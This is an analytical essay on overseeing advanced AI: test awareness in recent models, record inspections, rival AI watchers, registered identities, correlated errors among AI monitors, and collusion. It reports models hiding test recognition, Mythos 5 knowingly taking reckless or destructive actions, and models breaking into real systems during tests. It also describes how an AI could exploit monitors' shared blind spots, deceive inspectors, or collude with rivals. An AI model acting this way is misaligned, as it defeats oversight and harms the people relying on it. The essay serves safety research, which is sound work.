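Recent models more often suspect that they are being tested, according to developers' own reports from 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. Sonnet 5 also did better than its predecessor on most measures of alignment, or how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. The scores alone can't show how much of the improvement was real and how much came from recognising the tests. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 likewise described improvement on most of these measures, along with "some concerning hints" related to test awareness.

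Voiced suspicions are an imperfect measure of how often models recognise tests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did not always say so when it was aware of being tested. An increase in voiced suspicions could mean that models recognise more tests, or that they mention it more often when they do.

A safe model might also notice that a task looks artificial, say so, and still behave as it would anywhere else. A model's ability to recognize a test weakens the test only if that ability helps unsafe systems pass.

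Developers can partly check whether a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, describes how Anthropic looks for internal activity that suggests a model is aware of a test without saying so, then suppresses that activity and studies how the model behaves. If the model behaves just as well, test awareness probably doesn't explain its good results. If it behaves worse, its original score may have been too favourable. The method works only if researchers have found the right signals, and suppressing them might disturb something else in the model.

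Tests also still catch bad behaviour. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal activity indicated that the model was aware of crossing a line. This gives Goertzel some support, since a model that recognised every test and behaved perfectly in it would have left no such evidence. But this evidence doesn't show what the tests missed.

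A model that recognizes a test might even look worse than it is. Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation, and a model that believes this might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Even so, Anthropic later raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because the incidents had made it less certain.

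### Evidence beyond the test

In his 2007 chapter, Hughes discussed a proposal by Amy Smithson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought inspectors could check biotechnology sites without exposing commercial or military secrets. He replied that such systems "can inevitably be deceived". He never expected a single inspection to be enough and wanted many sources of information, including automated monitoring, laboratory records, vetted staff, scientific publications, unions and civic groups.

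A company that wanted to hide a project from inspectors would have to keep its engineers, its records and the union from revealing it. These sources are less help if the AI has deceived the company too. The engineers would honestly tell an inspector that the model had behaved perfectly, the records would show the same, and the union would have nothing to report.

In his essay on how AI might come about, Brin expects robots to fool people. He describes lying and lie detection as an arms race that humans have been in for at least a million years, and he thinks robots that learn from millions of conversations will lie better than any human. Even people who know that a robot's sad face is fake may respond to it, much as voters follow emotional cues against their own interests. Brin relies on rival AIs to warn people, but a rival would have to detect the deception and report it honestly, and people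 would still have to decide which AI to believe.

Inspectors can also examine a company's records, interview its staff and check how it uses its computers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, draws on training data, monitoring during training and patterns of use as well as tests. Training records can show what developers rewarded, though not necessarily what the model learned. Staff can say whether the company ran a test ten times and published the best result. Inspectors can use computing logs to find work that nobody approved. If a data centre used 10,000 chip-hours and approved jobs account for only 9,400, the company should explain the other 600. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that advanced research tends to need large investments, which outsiders might detect even without elaborate surveillance.

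Even a fairly weak check is valuable if the AI can't influence the result. In the earlier example, when the unsafe systems recognised the test, 940 systems passed, of which 180 were unsafe. Suppose an examination of the records clears 95 percent of the safe systems and 60 percent of the unsafe ones. That leaves 722 safe systems and 108 unsafe ones, so the chance that a cleared system is unsafe falls from 19 percent to 13 percent. A second behavioural test that unsafe systems passed 90 percent of the time would lower that chance only to 18 percent.

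The public usually has to rely on the company's own account of its checks. Three days after publishing the risk update, Anthropic clarified that testers had looked for weaknesses in one key component of its monitoring system, not in the full system. An inspector with access to the original records could check such details directly. But if an AI keeps or summarises those records, the inspector is relying on the AI again.

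None of these checks would expose a system that was only waiting to act. It would use no unexplained computing power and give the staff nothing to report, and in the smiley-face example it would have no plan to hide. An approval should therefore cover only the version that inspectors tested and the powers it had at the time. If the developer later gives the system control of a bank's payments, its earlier good conduct is weak evidence of how it will use that control.

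## Whether AI systems could watch one another

Inspectors who check the records themselves may be harder to fool, but they work at human speed, and a dangerous AI might work faster. The most direct answer to the objection about speed is to have AI systems check the records, because they can read millions of them before a committee could meet.

AI watchers would speed up some steps of oversight more than others, and people would get most of the speed only by letting the watchers act without asking them. Suppose a watcher detects a dangerous action within a minute and the company's halt system then needs 35 seconds, as OpenAI's does. If the watcher can order the halt itself, the whole response takes less than two minutes. If it first has to wake an executive who takes three hours to decide, the response takes about three hours.

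The watchers also have to improve about as fast as the AI they watch. A watcher that reacts quickly could still fall far behind if its owners replace it only once a year. Brin's scheme would rely on competition to drive this improvement.

### Rivals with a reason to restrain one another

In his essay on how AI might come about, Brin writes that if people fear one AI will become too clever to control, they should give it rivals that are just as smart and have a stake in stopping it. He compares this to the US Constitution, which set officials against one another so that none could take all the power.

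The scheme could fail if any of Brin's three conditions (independence, rough equality and a motive to watch) is missing. AIs that depend on one another may overlook the same danger or act as one. If one AI is much stronger, the others may see what it is doing but be unable to stop it. An AI that gains nothing by exposing a rival may not do so.

Brin hopes that people could hold the balance of power between competing AIs. The AIs would look for allies, and humans, though slow, might have resources to offer. If two groups of AIs controlled 48 and 46 percent of the world's computing power and people controlled the other 6 percent, either group could get a majority by winning people over, so both would have a reason to treat people well. If the split were 70, 24 and 6, the stronger group could ignore people. Brin admits that the idea "sounds iffy" but asks how else people would have any leverage.

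In a 2024 conversation with Goertzel on the Mindplex podcast, Brin said people should keep control of electricity and computer chips for another 20 or 30 years, which would give them bargaining power. Goertzel answered that there is no unified "us", because groups of people are trying to kill each other. If one country cut off an AI's electricity, a hostile country might supply it.

Brin also suggests that an intelligent machine might refuse to design a successor that would make it obsolete. Such refusals could slow a takeoff in which each AI builds a separate new one. The idea is less reassuring for an AI that rewrites itself, since that AI might not see the new version as a replacement.

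### An identity worth keeping

Brin proposed registered identities for AIs in a 2023 article for *Wired*, partly because an AI that can abandon its identity loses little by being exposed.

He explained the scheme on Mindplex. Every AI above a certain level of ability would register and keep its identity in a piece of computer memory at a known physical location. The rest of the AI could run anywhere. When it tried to do business with a bank, a government or a person, they could contact the registered memory, confirm the AI's identity and look up its reputation. If enough of them turned away unregistered AIs, those AIs would earn less and could buy fewer chips.

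Suppose an AI could gain $100 million by cheating, with a 50 percent chance of exposure. If exposure would destroy a reputation worth $300 million, the average loss is $150 million, so cheating doesn't pay. But if the AI can replace its identity for $10 million, the average loss falls to $5 million and cheating becomes profitable.

The deterrent is weakest where people need it most, against an AI that expects to take control of the world. Such an AI would not need customers afterwards, so it might sacrifice its reputation. Registered identities are more promising against fraud and early misconduct. Catching an AI at that stage might also keep it from becoming strong enough to attempt something more serious.

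Goertzel liked the plan but would rather prove identity with cryptography than with a physical chip, because soldiers or spies could seize a chip. Brin wants a chip because it is physically accessible, so people can find it if an AI goes rogue. Goertzel also expected trouble between countries, since American businesses might refuse identities issued in Russia or Iran.

Adoption may be the hardest part. About seven years before the podcast, Goertzel and a colleague told people from Interpol that cameras should attach a proof of origin to every picture, so that news organisations could recognise fakes. He said the technical solution was obvious, but it needed hardware makers, software firms and media companies to cooperate, and fakes spread anyway. But banks in many countries already have to verify their customers, and Goertzel thought those rules would naturally extend to AIs that handle money.

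Copies complicate the scheme further. If an AI runs as 1,000 copies and one of them cheats, customers need to know whether the other 999 share its bad reputation. The AI can treat each copy as disposable if reputations are separate, but if they are shared, one faulty or hacked copy could ruin an otherwise honest business.

### Democratic oversight at machine speed

While Brin wants AIs to police one another, Hughes (2018), in *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance*, wants them to strengthen voters. Governments were already using software to find tax cheats and advise judges on bail. Hughes thought citizens could not hold such systems to account with town hall meetings, journalism and demonstrations alone, and that democratic oversight would have to be automated too.

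He proposed tools that monitor governments and companies, and others that help citizens debate, organise and make decisions. Some early versions existed. Kenyans used an app called Ushahidi to report violence and fraud during elections, and American election monitors adopted it in 2016. Researchers had trained a program on 70,000 bills from the US Congress to predict which would pass.

A citizens' group could use AI tools to compare each new version of an AI company's safety framework with the previous one, and have a complaint ready within minutes. But the tools would not have access to the confidential summaries that California receives about internal models. Automation helps citizens use information they can already get, but they would still need better disclosure laws to get the rest. Companies could use the same tools to lobby faster.

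Hughes also wanted citizens to enhance their own minds, eventually by connecting their brains to computers, because he thought unenhanced people would not keep up with automated government. Such connections are a distant prospect and might not be enough. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that Kurzweil, who favours them, expected them to keep people level with AGIs for only a couple more decades.

Hughes would ideally like a system with no consciousness or will of its own that carries out democratic decisions, while Brin wants AIs with a sense of self and something to lose. A watcher with no aims has no motive to betray people, but it also has no motive to find the truth, so it is only as thorough as its owners make it. Hughes accepts Bostrom's argument that even a superintelligent tool without a will could cause a catastrophe.

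AI inspectors might also help with the secrecy that has obstructed arms treaties. The researcher Carl Shulman, whose proposals Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, suggested inspectors that could examine everything but report only treaty violations. An inspector limited to one "yes" or "no" a month would reveal at most 12 bits a year, far too little to describe a secret weapon. A government that refuses foreign inspectors might accept this arrangement.

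A dishonest AI inspector would look the same from outside as an honest one, because it could send "no violation" every month. Each country would have to be sure that the other had not given the inspector a secret loyalty. The two countries could build the inspector together, or each could install its own in the other's facilities and investigate if either inspector reported a violation.

Goertzel and Pitt proposed a network of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would monitor the world and stop any one of them from suddenly gaining too much power. Sotala and Yampolskiy agree that such a network would be better than people at detecting an AI that had begun to improve itself rapidly. They add that a single AGI might outwit even a network a hundred times as intelligent as humanity.

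### Whether the watchers must already be safe

Sotala and Yampolskiy's main objection to AI enforcement is that it depends on the thing it is supposed to provide. Their argument has five steps:

1. Some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values, however people treat them.
2. Society therefore needs a way to keep those AGIs from gaining much power.
3. Even in a soft takeoff, AGIs will eventually be too powerful for people or narrow AI to restrain, so other AGIs will have to do it.
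4. Those AGIs must conform to human values, so people must first know how to build AGIs that do.
5. If people know how to do that, the right design could lead to a good outcome even in a hard takeoff, so it makes more sense to work on the design.

They also think enforcement requires a soft takeoff, because in a hard one a small group of AGIs could take over before any society of watchers existed.

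The fourth step sets a stricter requirement than watching seems to need. A company can expose a competitor's dangerous product out of pure greed, and Brin would say that AIs could expose one another out of self-interest too. A watcher has to recognise a certain kind of danger and report it truthfully, which is narrower than caring about everything people care about. The fifth step is also uncertain. A method that made a modest watcher trustworthy might fail on a far more capable system, so people could learn to build good watchers before they learned to build a safe superintelligence.

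Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, proposed using modest watchers to supervise much stronger ones. People would check an AI slightly more capable than themselves, which would check one slightly more capable than itself, and so on up to a superintelligence. If the chain has ten links and each check is 95 percent reliable, the chance that all ten work is only about 60 percent:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

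Sotala and Yampolskiy suspect that building a chain of AI systems that watch one another is harder than building one safe AI, and people would still need a trustworthy system at the bottom.

Brin's rivals stand side by side, so one failure need not ruin the scheme. It might be enough that they do not all fail together. Whether this is true depends on what people need the rivals to do. To raise an alarm, one honest AI that sees the danger may be enough. To stop a powerful AI by force, most of the others probably have to join in. Suppose five equally strong AIs each have a 20 percent chance of turning against people, and these chances are independent:

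At least one stays honest: 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 99.97%

At least three stay honest: about 94%

A 6 percent chance that the majority turns hostile is a terrible risk if people have no power of their own. If people can still switch off the data centres, they need the AI systems only to raise the alarm, and the risk is about one in 3,000. Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection is therefore much stronger after people have lost control of the physical world than before.

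An alarm is useful only if people believe it. If each of the five AIs independently raises a false alarm in 5 percent of cases, there will be at least one false alarm in about 23 percent of cases. Brin's rewards for exposing a rival also give an AI a reason to invent accusations. The best protection is to demand evidence that people can check, such as a test they can repeat, because finding a flaw is often much harder than confirming it. But demanding evidence would not expose an AI that was only waiting to act.

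### How often models make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that the AIs fail independently. Suppose instead that five watchers each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions, and a shared fault, such as a gap in their training, makes all of them miss the same 5 percent. The table gives the chance that every watcher misses an action.

| Number of watchers | If their misses are independent | With a 5% common fault |
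| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5% |

The shared fault makes a group of five watchers about 150 times as likely to miss a danger, and adding more hardly helps. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because it assumes dangerous actions occur at random. An AI that discovered the blind spot could choose to act there every time.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often real models make the same mistakes. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

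| Leaderboard | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helm | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies, and on Helm accuracy mattered more than company. Models from different companies are also not necessarily independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

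Random guessing is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and two people who took the same test would also tend to choose the same ones. Some official answers in tests like these are also wrong, so two good models might both lose a point for giving the correct answer. Such mistakes would make up a growing share of the "errors" as models improved, and could explain part of the link with accuracy.

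*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, and the measure corrected for this. It also used the probability each model gave to every possible answer, whereas Kim and colleagues had used only the model's final choice. More capable models were still more similar. Harder questions explained little of the increase, and a preliminary test suggested that changing models' internal structure might not be enough to prevent it. Goel and colleagues warn that as mistakes become harder for people to find, people will rely more on AI oversight while the overseers' mistakes become more alike.

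These results come from exam questions, and a watcher that looks for sabotage might make quite different errors. The studies also date from early and mid-2025. A newer one is closer to the problem of oversight, though it too uses simple statements of fact. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models both accepted the same false claim. If both models wrongly accept a share p of false claims, and ρ measures how strongly their errors go together, then:

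both wrong = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Independent errors have a ρ of 0. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgments from their internal activity with one simple method, ρ averaged 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. For two watchers that are each wrong 10 percent of the time, the formula gives:

- 1 percent both wrong, if errors are independent
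- 3.3 percent, for different families
- 4.2 percent, for the same family
- 2 percent, for the same family, if each watcher is wrong only 5 percent of the time

In this example, halving the error rate helps more than choosing a watcher from another family. Mixing families also made little difference in the experiment. Both models in a pair accepted a false claim 9.8 percent of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9 percent when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the models' activity, mixed pairs did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. This is a problem for a regulator that hopes to get independence by hiring two AI companies instead of one.

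Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. An evaluator asks two models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they must share a mistake. A regulator could test watchers this way on questions whose answers nobody knows. But models that are wrong without contradicting themselves would still pass, and a watcher that intended to deceive people would presumably avoid contradictions.

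Adding judges to a panel helps less than it appears to. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much independent information as two votes. If each judge is right 80 percent of the time, like the consultants in the earlier example, two independent judges who agree give odds of 16 to 1 that they are right, while nine would give odds of about 262,000 to 1.

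In his May 2026 update, Brin notes that language models had passed behavioural traits to new models through hidden signals in training data, even after being told not to. He takes this as evidence that AIs will reproduce themselves despite guardrails. This transfer also threatens his first condition, because an AI trained on a rival's output might pick up some of the rival's faults.

### How equal the rivals are

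The leading companies seem fairly well matched. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography at about the same time, which suggests neither had a decisive lead in that field. In late 2026, the best models that anyone could download were some months behind the best commercial ones.

Whether a lag of a few months matters depends on the ability. Suppose a citizens' group uses a downloadable model that is six months behind the system it watches. At the recent rate of improvement in research efficiency reported in TasteVal, the group's model would be a quarter as efficient as the system. The quality of final results improved much more slowly, so the system would lead by a factor of only 1.3 on that measure.

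A weaker AI monitor can catch careless mistakes, but it has trouble judging a system that knows more than it does. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the answers of others, it overrated less accurate models because it shared many of their mistakes. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down when they were right and it was wrong. A weak monitor could raise so many false alarms about a stronger AI that people stop listening.

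A company's internal models are the hardest to pair with a watcher of similar ability, since they may be far ahead of anything on the market. The models closest in ability are probably inside rival companies, which have no access to the model being watched. The company can use its own next-best model as the watcher, but the same staff built both with the same data and training methods, so that watcher is the least independent one available.

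Brin's first two conditions are therefore hard to meet together. The watcher best able to understand a leading AI is likely to resemble it, and Goel and colleagues' results suggest that even AIs from rival companies become more alike as they improve. Hanson expected AIs to share standard parts, which would make them even more alike.

A regulator could ease both problems by running one company's model as an inspector inside another company's data centre, with its reports limited in the way Shulman suggested. The companies would have to protect the inspecting model from theft and keep their own secrets from it. This would be awkward but possible, and far easier to arrange while people still control the data centres.

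### Collusion, and laws without shared values

Rivals that see the same danger might still decide to share the benefits instead of reporting it, though so far this is an argument about what powerful AIs could do. Goertzel pointed out on Mindplex that 10,000 AIs of similar strength could merge into a single mind, which 10,000 people cannot do. For the AIs to keep watching one another, most of them would have to want to stay separate. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGIs of similar design might coordinate much better than people do, and that there may be no clear line between many AGIs and one AGI spread over many machines.

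Brin addressed his reply to the AIs themselves. He told them that a single merged mind would have nobody to correct its delusions, and that the only civilisation ever to build AI had refused to let a single ruler dominate. Goertzel agreed that mutual accountability would be vital in the early years, when AGIs would still be allied with competing groups of people. He was less sure that a superintelligence would need it, since it might be able to correct its own errors without rivals.

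Even if Brin is right about merging, AIs could keep criticising one another and still leave people out. Companies in a cartel compete over many things while they agree to overcharge their customers. The usual remedy is to reward whichever member reports the others first. If five AIs expect $20 million each from a fraud, a reward of $30 million could break up the plan. No government could offer more than a share in control of the world, so rewards work best against small conspiracies formed while the AIs still expect to need human money.

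Hanson doubts that AIs need to share human values. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary, he wants laws that both people and AGIs have an interest in upholding. If trade is the best way for AGIs to get what they want, people need not care much about what AGIs want, as long as AGIs respect people's property. People might then live on a small share of a much larger economy. If the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept 1 percent of it, they would have ten times as much as they have today.

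This is a serious answer to the fourth step of the argument against AI enforcement, because it relies on a shared interest in the law rather than on shared values. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that the interest would last. AGIs might find it more profitable to replace people than to trade with them. Engines replaced horses in this way, by making their work worth less than their feed, and the number of working horses in Britain fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Unlike horses, people can own property, but clever AGIs might persuade them to trade it away without breaking any law.

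Hanson's idea resembles the way societies treat old people, who keep their savings even though younger people could band together and take them. The comparison is limited because younger people expect to be old one day, while no AI expects to become human. People would be safer if the AIs relied on the same property law to deal with one another, because an AI that let its rivals rob people might reasonably fear being robbed next.
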